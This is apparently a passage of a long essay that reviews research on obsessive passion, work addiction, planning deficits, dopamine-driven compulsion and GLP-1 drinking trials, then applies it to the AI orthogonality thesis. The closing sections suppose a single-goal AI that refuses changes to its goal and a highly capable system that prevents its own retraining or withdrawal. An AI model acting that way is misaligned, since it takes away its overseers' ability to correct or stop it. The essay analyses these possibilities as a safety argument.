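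Vallerand calls a passion harmonious if the person controls it, and obsessive if it comes to control the person. According to his laboratory, harmonious passion develops when people freely accept an activity as important to them. Obsessive passion develops under pressure, from other people or from themselves, usually because something else depends on the activity. For example, a pianist might feel that she is worth something only on days when she has played well. Lalande (2017), in *Obsessive passion*, explains that people with a harmonious passion can choose when to stop, and can turn their attention elsewhere when something prevents them from doing the activity. If the pianist with an obsessive passion breaks a finger, she may think about little except playing until it heals.

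Obsessive passion is a difficult case for the competing-aims view. Frankfurt's willing addict is happy with his craving, but a pianist with an obsessive passion may love playing and still wish she felt less compelled to play. She might use her intelligence to find more time to practise or to limit her practice to two hours a day. To predict which, a researcher would have to ask her how she feels about the compulsion as well as the piano.

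Nobody seems to have tested whether either kind of passion is more common among people with higher IQs. Passion researchers have mostly studied other questions. For example, *The psychology of passion* (Curran, Hill and colleagues, 2015) combined 94 studies on how the two kinds relate to well-being, motivation, thinking and performance. Bright children might be more at risk of obsessive passion, because adults praise their results so much that they may come to depend on the praise, but they might equally be less at risk because they are good at several things. A researcher could settle this fairly easily by giving the same few hundred people an IQ test and a passion questionnaire.

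### Compulsive overwork

*Intact habit learning in work addiction* defines work addiction as a compulsive drive to work too much despite the harm it does. Neither of the main psychiatric manuals lists it as a diagnosis, and researchers disagree about its definition. Estimates of its prevalence range from about 7 to 40 per cent, depending on the country, which suggests that some questionnaires count many people who are merely busy. Someone can work long hours without being addicted, such as a nurse who works double shifts to pay off a debt and will stop once she has paid it.

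There seems to be no direct study of IQ and work addiction, but education is a rough substitute for IQ. *The Prevalence of Workaholism* reports a national survey of Norwegian employees. People with more education had higher average scores for work addiction, but education made no difference once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. This gives no reason to think that intelligent people are much more or less prone to work addiction, though people with the same education can differ a lot in IQ.

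Berta, Pesthy and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropsychological profile of work addiction*, gave mental tests to 101 Hungarian workers, including 39 whose scores put them at high risk of work addiction. In one test, people pressed a key when they saw one letter and held back when they saw another. The high-risk group found it harder to hold back. In a memory test, they were better than the others at judging whether a letter matched the one just before it, but worse at judging whether it matched the letter two places back, which requires constantly updating what is held in memory.

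If these results reflect lasting differences between people, they suggest that compulsive workers have weaker self-control rather than more intelligence. But ELTE PPK's *A first-ever study on the cognitive processes of work addicts*, a summary from the researchers' university, says nobody knows whether the weaker self-control or the compulsive work came first. Exhaustion from overwork might be enough to cause poor scores on such tests. Most participants also had degrees, so the study provides little evidence about workers with less education.

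### A mathematician and her problem

Suppose a 45-year-old mathematician has spent six years on one unsolved problem. She works 80 hours a week, has stopped taking her blood pressure pills because they make her drowsy, and rarely sees her children awake. A work addiction questionnaire would probably identify her as addicted. The Association for Psychological Science's *Workaholism Tied to Several Psychiatric Disorders* quotes items from one such questionnaire, including whether people neglect hobbies and exercise for work and whether work has damaged their health. She would have to say yes to both, but her answers would not show whether she could stop.

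Suppose also that she has a 33 per cent chance of solving the problem within five years if she works 80 hours a week, and a 30 per cent chance if she works 50. The longer week adds about 7,500 hours over five years and raises her chance by three percentage points. She may think this is worth it because she has wanted to solve the problem since she was a student. Most people would not think the gain was worth the extra hours, but that does not make her compulsive.

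Then she has a minor stroke. Her doctor tells her to sleep more and take the pills, and she badly wants to see her children grow up. If she is committed to the problem, she will cut her hours, since doing so only slightly lowers her chance of solving it. If she agrees that the extra hours are no longer worth it and still works them, her pursuit has become compulsive.

Other signs could show this sooner. If she makes so many mistakes after midnight that she throws the pages away each morning, her late nights aren't advancing the proof, and she may be staying up to avoid the unease she feels when she stops. A week away from her desk would also be revealing, because a committed mathematician might miss the problem but enjoy the beach, whereas a compulsive one might hide in the bathroom with a notebook.

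The hardest case is when she no longer cares about her health or her children. Her work would then harm them without harming any of her aims, so it would not count as compulsive pursuit. But that seems wrong if six years of obsession made her stop caring. Asking her what she wanted before she started would help, though people sometimes change their minds about what matters for good reasons.

Her intelligence could either curb her obsession or prolong it. She is better placed than most people to see that the extra hours gain her little. But nobody can reliably estimate the chance of proving an open theorem, so she can always argue that the next month will be the important one. Intelligence could also prolong an obsession without any self-deception, by making progress possible. A less able mathematician would probably have got stuck in the first year and given up, whereas she keeps finding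 partial results that hold her interest and reward her for going on.

### Why famous geniuses are a poor guide

Biographies cover a selected sample of people and are full of obsessives like this mathematician, which is why people often picture a genius that way. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 equally able mathematicians are obsessive, and that 3 per cent of the obsessive ones become famous, compared with 1 per cent of the others. That makes 3 famous obsessives and 9 other famous mathematicians. If biographers write about all 3 obsessives, who make better stories, but only 3 of the other 9, half of the mathematicians in biographies will be obsessive, compared with a tenth of the original 1,000.

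Studying great achievers alone, however carefully, doesn't solve this. Lubinski and Benbow quote Charles Murray, who ranked the leading figures in 21 fields, including art, mathematics and philosophy. When an interviewer asked what those at the top had in common, he replied, "How hard they worked." He may well be right, but his ranking cannot show how many others worked just as hard and achieved nothing anyone remembers.

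The study of precocious youth is better evidence because the researchers chose its gifted participants as children, before anyone knew how their lives would turn out. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed up 1,650 people who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at 13. About forty years later, 4.1 per cent had earned tenure at a major research university. That is far more than one would expect in the general population, but most of the participants did not become eminent.

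This study may still have missed some obsessive people. About three in ten of those in the top 1 in 10,000 did not take the survey at age 50, and someone who thinks about one problem all day may be especially unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire.

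## Whether compulsion comes from weak planning or altered wanting

The mathematician who knows that her late nights gain her nothing may keep working them for either of two reasons. She might sit down at her desk after dinner out of habit, without thinking about where the evening will lead, or she might think about it clearly and still want to be at the desk more than anywhere else. Intelligence should help if compulsion comes from weak planning, because more intelligent people tend to plan better, but it may make little difference if compulsion comes from a change in what a person wants.

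### A game that separates planning from habit

In psychology, goal-directed control means choosing actions by the results one expects, and habit means repeating what has worked before. A man who drives towards his old office on the first morning of a new job is acting from habit. He knows where the new office is, but that knowledge doesn't affect his driving until he stops to think.

Researchers often measure the difference with a computer game called the two-step task. *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* (Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues, 2016) used a version in which the player first chooses between two pictures. The left one leads to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and an orange screen 30 per cent, and the right one does the reverse. Each screen offers two more pictures, and the player picks one to try to win 25 cents. The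 chance of winning with each of these pictures drifts slowly over 200 rounds, so the player has to keep track of which is best.

Suppose a player chooses the left picture, lands unexpectedly on the orange screen and wins. Someone who repeats whatever paid off will choose the left picture again. Someone who plans will switch to the right picture, because it leads to the orange screen 70 per cent of the time and the left one only 30 per cent. If the left picture had led to the blue screen as usual, both players would choose it again after a win. The planning score therefore depends on whether a player responds differently to wins that came by the usual and unusual routes. Most people do some planning and some repeating.

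The game is a better test of planning than of habit. In earlier experiments that Gillan and colleagues cite, people with low planning scores were more likely to keep up a habit after its reward had become worthless. The score for simple repetition did not predict this, so a poor result shows that someone plans less, not that they form stronger habits.

### Planning, compulsive symptoms and IQ

Gillan and colleagues first tested 548 Americans online. Planning scores were 14 per cent lower for each additional standard deviation of reported OCD symptoms, while depression and anxiety made no significant difference. The researchers then tested another 1,413 people, who also completed nine questionnaires. Symptoms of OCD, eating disorders, alcohol addiction and impulsiveness were all associated with less planning, but depression, apathy and two kinds of anxiety were not.

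Because the questionnaires overlapped, the researchers regrouped all 209 questions by which answers tended to go together. One group combined compulsive acts with intrusive thoughts, and people who scored one standard deviation higher on it planned 17 per cent less on average. Questions about keeping control over food did not fit well in this group, which makes sense if people with anorexia choose their food by a strict rule.

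The link is fairly reliable but weak. When the researchers searched for the questions that best predicted planning, the predictions correlated with people's actual planning scores at only about 0.11, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation. The game and the questionnaires are both imprecise, so the true link is probably stronger. Age does not fit the pattern, because older people planned less than younger ones but reported fewer symptoms on all nine questionnaires.

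Gillan and colleagues estimated IQ with only five visual puzzles, though scores on this test correlate at 0.77 with scores on a much longer one. People with higher scores planned more. The researchers held IQ constant when they compared planning with symptoms, so lower intelligence is unlikely to explain why people with compulsive symptoms planned less. But because IQ was held constant, their main result cannot show how much a high IQ protects against compulsion.

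A rough calculation suggests that higher intelligence would reduce compulsion only slightly if it worked by improving planning. Suppose that IQ correlates with planning at 0.3, and planning with compulsive symptoms at -0.2, which is nearly twice the strength of the link in the online sample. If IQ affected compulsion only through planning, it would correlate with symptoms at 0.3 × -0.2 = -0.06, so someone with 15 more IQ points would have symptoms only 0.06 standard deviations lower on average. That difference is compatible with the small IQ gap in OCD, but it is far too small to explain why Norwegian men with higher scores had about half the odds of a drug abuse diagnosis.

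### The same game with patients

Patients with several disorders also plan less. *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes an early study in which people with binge eating disorder, people addicted to cocaine or methamphetamine, and people with OCD all made fewer goal-directed choices than healthy volunteers. Some of the same researchers later found that people with OCD planned less than volunteers when playing to win money, but more when playing to avoid losing it. If that is right, people with OCD can plan well when they are trying to prevent something bad, which is what most of them are trying to do when they check the stove.

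In 2020, Gillan and other colleagues gave the game to nearly 300 people diagnosed with OCD, an anxiety disorder or both. A diagnosis of OCD made no difference to planning, but people with more compulsive symptoms planned less, whatever their diagnosis. This supports the online results, but it also means that a person can have OCD and plan no worse than other anxious people.

Most of these studies tested people only once, so they cannot show whether weak planning leads to compulsion or the other way round. Solly and colleagues describe a study that followed young adult gamblers for three years. Those who were worse at adapting when the rules of a test changed were more likely to still have gambling symptoms at the end. Even this study does not show that inflexibility keeps people gambling, because the gamblers with the worst problems at the start might also have been the least flexible.

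Weak planning and habit are compatible explanations. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* suggests that weak planning lets habits take over. But as Solly and colleagues point out, habit does not fully explain why people feel that they have lost control. A man who drives to his old office out of habit turns round as soon as he notices his mistake. But a woman who notices that she is pouring a fourth glass of wine may drink it anyway, and she may have driven across town to buy the bottle.

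### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that wanting and liking depend on different brain processes. Liking, in their sense, is the pleasure of having something, and wanting is the pull that the thing, or a reminder of it, exerts on a person's attention and actions. People usually want what they like, but a smoker may feel a strong pull towards a cigarette she knows she will barely enjoy.

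Berridge and Robinson's best evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do. They destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of rats' brains that respond to rewards. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when given sugar water by mouth. Other researchers bred mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. These mice ran faster to get a sweet treat but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

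Berridge and Robinson think that addictive drugs make the wanting system more sensitive to the drug and to things associated with it, such as the sight of a syringe. This change can last for years after a person stops taking the drug. Wanting can then grow while liking stays the same or fades, and it can conflict with what the person thinks is best. On this theory, a woman could correctly predict that the next dose will disappoint her and still feel driven to take it. Better predictions would not weaken her urge, although they might help her avoid places that trigger it.

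The theory is less well established in people. Researchers in Chicago gave young drinkers alcohol in a laboratory and tested them again over the next ten years. Those who developed alcohol use disorder continued to like alcohol as well as want it, so addiction does not require a loss of pleasure. Berridge and Robinson could still be right, because wanting could become excessive even in someone who still enjoys the drug. But the finding makes it harder to show that wanting has separated from liking in an ordinary drinker.

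### Addiction as a choice made in distress

The psychologist Lee Hogarth argues that people with addictions mostly do plan. In a 2020 review of experiments on animals and people, he concluded that drug seeking is usually a goal-directed choice, which people make because they expect a great deal from the drug when they feel bad.

In one common experiment, smokers choose repeatedly between cigarettes and food, or drinkers between alcohol and food. More dependent people choose the drug more often. They choose it less if they have just had some or have read a health warning, which would be surprising if they were acting from habit. Putting people in a bad mood makes them choose it more, especially if they normally drink or smoke to cope.

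Hogarth is sceptical of the evidence for habit. Laboratory animals that take drugs form habits when they have only one lever to press, but often stop behaving habitually when they have a real choice. In one set of experiments by other researchers, rats with a long history of taking heroin or methamphetamine nearly always chose time with another rat over the drug. Hogarth also reports that most human studies found no stronger tendency towards habit in drug users. He thinks the exceptions may come from participants who lost interest in the task and never learned how it worked.

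That objection could apply to the two-step task. In Gillan and colleagues' online sample, people who said they disliked puzzles or complex problems had lower planning scores, and the researchers think these answers reflect people's willingness to engage with the game. However, three-quarters of the questions that predicted poor planning belonged to the group about compulsive acts and intrusive thoughts, so boredom probably does not explain the whole result.

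If Hogarth is right, intelligence could either reduce compulsive behavior or help sustain it. A widower might drink because his evenings are unbearable. If he is clever, he might realize that he feels better on the days he sees his brother, and arrange to see him more often. He might equally work out how to drink every evening without his brother noticing. Feeling less miserable would help him most, and being good at solving puzzles does little to relieve grief.

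Hogarth's account and Berridge and Robinson's theory both attribute addiction to a change in how much a person wants the drug. They differ over whether the person expects something good from it. Hogarth's account seems to fit the widower better, since he is right that whisky will numb him for a few hours. It is less convincing for people who start to want something intensely because they took a pill.

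### Gambling caused by dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. In 2005, neurologists at the Mayo Clinic described 11 patients who had become compulsive gamblers while taking these drugs. Seven had begun gambling compulsively within three months of starting the drug or increasing the dose.

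A survey of 3,090 patients, published in 2010, found that 17 per cent of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one of four compulsions (gambling, shopping, sex or binge eating), compared with 7 per cent of the others. The risk over several years is higher. French researchers followed about 400 patients and found that roughly half of those who had ever taken an agonist developed such a problem within five years, compared with about 12 per cent of those who never had.

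Parkinson's disease itself does not seem to be the cause, because people who take the same drugs for restless legs syndrome also develop compulsions. In a study of 100 such patients, 17 had developed one.

The compulsions usually fade when patients come off the drug. Researchers in Philadelphia followed up 12 people with Parkinson's disease who had stopped taking an agonist or greatly reduced the dose, and 10 of them no longer had a diagnosable compulsion. The group was small, and the patients had good reason to say they were better. Some patients cannot stop taking the drug because withdrawal makes them anxious and miserable. Still, if a man with no history of gambling starts within weeks of a new prescription and loses interest after giving it up, the drug is the most likely cause.

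These patients also provide some of the best human evidence that wanting is separate from liking. Some people with Parkinson's disease take far more of their medicine than they need. A small brain-scanning study found that the medicine released more dopamine in these patients than in others. The size of the release was related to how much they said they wanted the medicine, but not to how much they said they liked it.

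Tests of these patients' thinking have had mixed results. An Italian team compared 21 gamblers who had Parkinson's disease with 42 other patients and found that the gamblers did at least as well on mental tests, and better on some. Another Italian team compared 15 gamblers with 15 other patients and found that the gamblers did worse on several tests of memory and planning. Both studies compared different people, whereas the best evidence would be IQ scores for the same patients before, during and after taking the drug. Nobody seems to have published these for a large group. The evidence so far suggests that patients can start gambling compulsively without any obvious loss of intelligence, but a loss of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

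### Smokers who lost the urge

Brain damage can also remove a drive. In 2007, Nasir Naqvi, Antoine Bechara and colleagues described a man who had smoked more than 40 cigarettes a day, enjoyed it and had no plans to stop. Then a stroke damaged his insula, a brain region that helps people sense the state of their bodies, and he never smoked again. He said his body had forgotten the urge to smoke.

The researchers then questioned 69 people who smoked when they suffered brain damage. Of the 19 whose damage included the insula, 12 had quit within a day, found it easy, and never resumed or felt an urge to. Only 4 of the other 50 had quit in this way. Fear after a stroke leads many people to give up cigarettes, but it probably doesn't explain this difference, because it should be about equally strong wherever the damage is. However, the patients were recalling events from years earlier, and 7 of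 the 19 had not lost their addiction in this way.

In 2022, Juho Joutsa and colleagues combined many of these patients with a second group, for a total of 129. Damage in many different places had ended people's addictions, but those places tended to belong to a single network of brain regions. The researchers also checked whether damage connected to this network predicted 37 other psychological measures, including results on mental tests, and found that the pattern was specific to addiction.

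So the brain damage that frees people from cigarettes does not seem to be simply damage that lowers cognitive ability. This evidence about cognition is indirect, because it comes from comparing brain regions across patients rather than from testing smokers before and after a stroke. The patients who quit easily did so because they lost the urge to smoke, not because they became better at resisting it.

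### Drugs that reduce the desire to drink

Neither strokes nor prescriptions for Parkinson's disease are randomly assigned, so randomised trials of a drug that weakens a drive would be better evidence. Several trials have now tested GLP-1 drugs on people with alcohol use disorder. The best known of these drugs is semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. They imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Some patients noticed that they had lost interest in alcohol as well as food.

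In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial so far of semaglutide for this disorder. They recruited 108 people in Copenhagen with obesity and alcohol use disorder who wanted help with their drinking. For 26 weeks, half received injections of semaglutide and half injections of salt water, and everyone could have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy.

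At the start, both groups had about 17 heavy drinking days a month, meaning days with roughly five or more standard drinks for a man or four or more for a woman. By the end, this fell to about 5 days with semaglutide and 9 with placebo. Craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and by 6.1 with placebo.

The placebo group's improvement is weak evidence that planning works too. The therapy taught people strategies for dealing with craving and avoiding relapse, and those on placebo reported drinking about 46 per cent less alcohol. But the average blood level of a chemical that the body makes from alcohol fell clearly in the semaglutide group and did not change in the placebo group, so people on placebo had probably cut down less than they said.

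The same pattern appeared in a trial of a newer drug, pemvidutide, whose results Altimmune announced in July 2026. According to Fierce Biotech, patients on the drug reported 4.2 fewer heavy drinking days a week, and those on placebo 2.75 fewer. The chemical fell by 38 per cent with pemvidutide but rose by 5.9 per cent with placebo. Eli Lilly is running two much larger trials of another drug, brenipatide, each meant to enrol 1,100 people.

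Christian Hendershot and colleagues' *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025) reports a smaller trial that bears more directly on wanting. The 48 participants had alcohol use disorder but were not seeking treatment. After several weeks, those given a low dose of semaglutide drank less than the placebo group when offered alcohol in a laboratory. They also reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, although they drank on about as many days. HMP Global Learning Network's *Semaglutide Reduces Cravings in Adults with Alcohol Use Disorder* quotes the researchers as saying that this happened without "volitional attempts to reduce drinking". Since the participants were not trying to cut down, better planning is unlikely to explain the change.

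Feeling sick is a more serious rival explanation. In the Copenhagen trial, 57 per cent of people on semaglutide had nausea, compared with 7 per cent on placebo. Someone who feels sick may turn down a beer without wanting alcohol any less in general. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, add that the drugs slow stomach emptying and make people feel full sooner. They suggest comparing GLP-1 drugs with other treatments that cause similar weight loss, and checking whether people still drink less after the nausea passes. Many patients may also have guessed from the nausea that they were getting the real drug, which could have affected what they reported.

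Laboratory tests of craving have been less encouraging than reports from daily life. Joseph Schacht and colleagues gave 50 people semaglutide tablets or placebo for eight weeks. Psychiatric News Alert's *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) reports that when participants held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes, those on semaglutide craved it about as much as those on placebo. Outside the laboratory, the semaglutide group had fewer cravings and drank less at a time. *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (Kelley, 2026) reports that they also used cannabis on fewer days. A full stomach would not obviously explain that change. The drugs probably reduce wanting in many people, but nausea and fullness may account for some of the effect.

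### Whether the drugs changed anyone's thinking

Klausen and colleagues did not list cognitive tests among the outcomes of the Copenhagen semaglutide trial, but an earlier trial by many of the same researchers included them. In *Exenatide once weekly for alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Jensen and colleagues (2022) gave 127 people either a placebo or exenatide, another GLP-1 drug, for 26 weeks. A short test of memory, attention and speed showed no difference between the groups. Brain scans of some of the patients showed that exenatide had weakened the response of an area involved in reward to pictures of alcohol.

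Exenatide did not reduce heavy drinking overall, which was the trial's main test, so the trial is not a clear example of wanting changing while ability stayed the same. It is also the only one of these alcohol trials known to have measured cognition. The drug seemed to help the 30 patients with obesity but to make the 52 leanest patients drink heavily more often. The researchers looked at weight only after the trial, and more than half of the participants did not complete the full 26 weeks, so either result could be due to chance.

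Evidence from other illnesses makes a large effect on intelligence unlikely. In *Effect of glucagon like peptide-1 receptor agonist exenatide*, patients with raised pressure around the brain took tests before and after 12 weeks of treatment. Their scores for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose by 14.5 points with exenatide and 12.2 with placebo, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between the groups was not significant, and such large rises in both probably came mostly from practice. Novo Nordisk also announced in 2025 that its semaglutide tablets had failed to slow decline in two large trials of people with early Alzheimer's disease.

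Adding an IQ test at the beginning and end of the next large trial would be a cheap way to settle the matter. If anything, scores might rise slightly in people who stop drinking heavily, because their brains would be recovering from alcohol. The researchers would have to separate the effect of that recovery from any direct effect of the drug.

### The patient known as EVR

In the cases so far, one drive became stronger or weaker. The patient EVR, whom the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985, lost his ability to manage his life while his IQ remained high. He was a successful accountant with a family until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour along with much of the lower middle part of his frontal lobes.

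EVR recovered well physically, and his IQ was in the superior range (usually 120 or more). But he went into business with a man his friends had warned him about and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs, divorced, quickly remarried and divorced again. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving past each one to see how busy it was. He also refused to throw away dead houseplants, broken fans and stacks of old newspapers.

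Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reproduced some of this in the laboratory with a card game they invented in the 1990s. Players pick cards from four packs. Two packs pay $100 a card but carry fines totalling $1,250 for every ten cards, so a player who draws ten loses $250. The other two pay only $50 a card but carry fines of $250 for every ten, so the player gains $250. Healthy people gradually move to the packs with the smaller payments. EVR kept choosing from the losing packs, even when the researchers tested him again later.

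When psychologists described social problems to EVR, he could suggest several ways of handling each one and foresee the consequences, but after one such session he said he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio proposed that people normally have feelings about their options, which help them quickly reject most of the bad ones, and that EVR no longer had these feelings. If so, he could plan in the sense that IQ tests and interviews measure, but his plans weren't tied to anything he wanted strongly enough to guide his choice.

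EVR is good evidence that a high IQ is not enough to balance one's aims, which Pinker counts as part of intelligence. EVR is less useful as an example of compulsion. Apart from his hoarding, he did not pursue one thing at the expense of everything else, and his difficulty choosing restaurants looks more like too little wanting than too much. His doctors had to judge his earlier intelligence mainly from his career, so nobody can tell whether his IQ had fallen from an even higher level.

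### What separate changes leave open

These cases make it very likely that what a person wants can change a great deal while the abilities that IQ tests measure change little or not at all. The evidence is strongest on the direction in which wanting changes. It is weakest on how much ability changes, if at all, because most researchers used short tests or compared different patients.

Wanting and intelligence may still be related in ordinary life. A pill can lower a man's blood pressure without changing his diet, but his diet still affects his blood pressure. Similarly, a drug may stop someone craving alcohol without making her more intelligent, even if her intelligence had helped her avoid heavy drinking for years. The Scandinavian studies found that intelligence and addiction are related in the population, and the effects of dopamine agonists and semaglutide don't contradict that finding.

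People also don't give in to every drive that a drug produces. At the time of the 2010 survey, more than four in five patients on dopamine agonists had none of the four compulsions. Patients with at least one were more likely to be young, unmarried, smokers or related to someone with a gambling problem. Some of the patients without compulsions may never have felt a strong urge to gamble, while others may have felt one and resisted.

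Intelligence might help explain who resists, and Swedish researchers are well placed to test this. They could interview men whose IQs the army measured at 18 and who took a dopamine agonist for restless legs decades later, asking about their urges as well as their behaviour. Because the drug would have produced the urges in late middle age, family background and friends would be much less likely to explain them than in a study of teenage drinkers. If men with higher scores had equally strong urges but acted on them less often, that would be evidence that intelligence restrains a drive after it has taken hold. If they gambled just as much and their wives found out later, the service view would explain the result better.

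## What the human evidence shows about the orthogonality thesis

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for three different claims, so the two findings here do not really conflict. Some patients start gambling while taking a dopamine drug, without any obvious loss of intelligence, which seems to support the thesis, but highly intelligent men become addicted less often than other men, which seems to count against it.

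### Three claims with one name

Bostrom's claim is only about which minds are possible. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and his examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

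Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally and defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal.

A different claim is that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among the minds that exist, so that you can't predict what a person wants from their IQ. The thesis is easy to read this way because statisticians often call uncorrelated measures orthogonal. Armstrong comes close to this claim when he lists famous scientists of very different moral character, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with letter bombs. He thinks the list suggests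 that high intelligence has little effect on ethics. But it shows only that clever people vary, not how common each kind is.

People also use "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that a process such as evolution or AI training has no tendency to give its more intelligent products one sort of goal rather than another. This no-tendency claim matters most for predicting what goals AI systems will have. Suppose a company trains 1,000 highly capable systems, and 990 of them have the goals the company intended. The other ten would show that high capability can go with unintended goals, which is the possibility claim, but the no-tendency claim would be badly wrong.

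### What the human findings support

One intelligent person with a fixed, narrow goal is enough to show that intelligence and such a goal can coexist. The best human example is probably a woman with anorexia and an IQ of 120 who values thinness for its own sake for many years. Halsted is a weaker example because he struggled against his morphine habit and cared deeply about surgery. But even the woman's case shows only that an IQ of 120 can go with the goal of being thin, not what is possible for a mind far beyond the human range or for goals no human has had.

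Armstrong argues from the variety of human motives, which include those of saints, serial killers and people with obsessions and compulsions. He claims that engineers who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal a person has ever had, if only by copying that person's brain in software. They could then alter the copy, for example by replacing a devoted charity worker's wish to save lives with a wish to make paperclips. People with OCD are a poor example, since their rituals are usually not final goals. The argument works without them, though the step from saving lives to paperclips is speculative, as Armstrong admits.

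He has a better argument about minds far more intelligent than humans. Suppose someone builds an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the consequences of possible actions. A much simpler system with the goal of making paperclips could use the oracle to find which of its options would lead to the most paperclips, then choose that option. Together they would behave like a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why nobody could build the oracle or why nobody could connect it to the simpler system. The argument is good support for the possibility claim, and it doesn't depend on evidence about humans.

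The Scandinavian records are evidence against the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, but the evidence is indirect. The records cover diagnoses and convictions, not final goals, and someone with a high test score who stays sober may want a drink as much as anyone else. Even a very strong correlation could not refute the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, because a correlation allows exceptions.

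Human findings are least useful for judging whether processes other than human evolution and upbringing would produce the same tendencies. Nearly all of them come from people who share an evolutionary history and grew up in rich countries. Even among these people, the link between intelligence and narrow drives depends on circumstances. Childhood IQ predicted who became a smoker among Scots born in 1936, but not among those born in 1921. Human brains did not change in 15 years, so the difference must have come from something else, such as what people knew about cigarettes or how their friends regarded smoking. A link that can appear that quickly is unlikely to be a general law about intelligence that also applies to machines.

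### From balanced people to a balanced superintelligence

An optimist might argue that very intelligent people are rarely single-minded, and that their intelligence is the reason. If this effect continues above the human range and holds for machines, a superintelligence (a mind far better than any human at nearly everything) would not sacrifice everything else to one goal.

People are rarely single-minded, whether or not they are very intelligent. Most of the gifted Americans in the study of precocious youth worked fairly ordinary hours and cared more about their families than their jobs. In the Swedish conscript study, 96 per cent of the high scorers and 90 per cent of the low scorers never received a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder. If most people at every level of intelligence avoid compulsive pursuit, the main reason is probably something they have in common.

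Humans share a set of evolved drives. Nearly everyone gets hungry, tired and lonely, fears pain and loves at least a few other people. Bostrom points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. A person who tries to pursue only one goal has to struggle against these shared drives, while a machine might have none of them. This difference matters a great deal if the competing-aims view is right, because a machine with only one goal would have no other aims that it could use its intelligence to protect.

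Other people also help to keep a person's drives in check, through penalties such as divorce, dismissal and arrest. Most of the addicted American doctors stopped using drugs once a urine test could put their careers at risk. Intelligent people often have more to lose from such penalties, so some of the restraint that seems to come from intelligence may come from society. AI companies can similarly retrain or withdraw a system that misbehaves, but a system much more capable than the people in charge of it might be able to prevent this.

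The optimist also has to extend the human trend far beyond the data. The highest step on the Swedish army's scale began at an IQ of about 126, and the rate of alcohol and drug events fell by roughly a quarter with each step. If this continued for ten more steps, the rate would fall from 15 events per 10,000 men a year to less than one, but nobody scores high enough to check. An IQ score also describes how unusual a person's result is among other people, so it means very little to say that a machine has an IQ of 1,000. Even a score of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, and only about 8 billion people are alive.

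Addiction is also the wrong kind of evidence for the optimist's conclusion. Most people with an addiction have other final goals that conflict with taking the drug, and they take it more often than they would like. If intelligence protects people by helping them stick to what they care about most, the same ability would help a machine with a harmful main goal pursue it more steadily. The lower rate of addiction among intelligent people could therefore be a reason to worry about such a machine.

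### From clever addicts to single-minded machines

Other people draw the opposite lesson from addiction. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) discusses an imaginary superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, and writes that one of the best human approximations to its dedication is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to buy heroin. Häggström uses the addict only as an illustration, but a reader could argue from the example that if a clever person can be that single-minded, perhaps a clever machine would be too.

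Häggström's comparison with an addict supports the orthogonality thesis less than it appears to. His addict need not be intelligent, and the intelligent addicts researchers have studied were less single-minded. For example, the addicted doctors who stayed off drugs under monitoring probably could not have done so if they had wanted only the drug.

People with addictions also treat their own desires differently from an AI that wanted only paperclips. Bostrom expects almost any intelligent agent to protect its final goals from change. The AI would refuse any treatment that made it want paperclips less, because it would then make fewer of them. But the people in the Copenhagen semaglutide trial volunteered for injections that might make them want alcohol less. Patients with anorexia who resist treatment are more like the AI, but starvation may be affecting their judgement.

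Intelligent addicts give some support to the claim that high intelligence can coexist with a narrow goal. But even a wholly single-minded addict would be little evidence of how often AI training produces single-minded systems, because addictive drugs act on an evolved system of wanting, and an AI system may have nothing like it.

Häggström's main argument does not depend on addicts. He asks how the paperclip maker would decide whether to start preserving ecosystems instead. It could compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it has. There are odd exceptions. For example, if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changed its goal, and promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it did, the machine would agree to change because that would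 leave more paperclips.

This reasoning works for an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal, but it does not show that training will produce such agents. Humans show that intelligent minds can also have many goals, often without being sure what those goals are.

### Whether intelligent minds revise their goals

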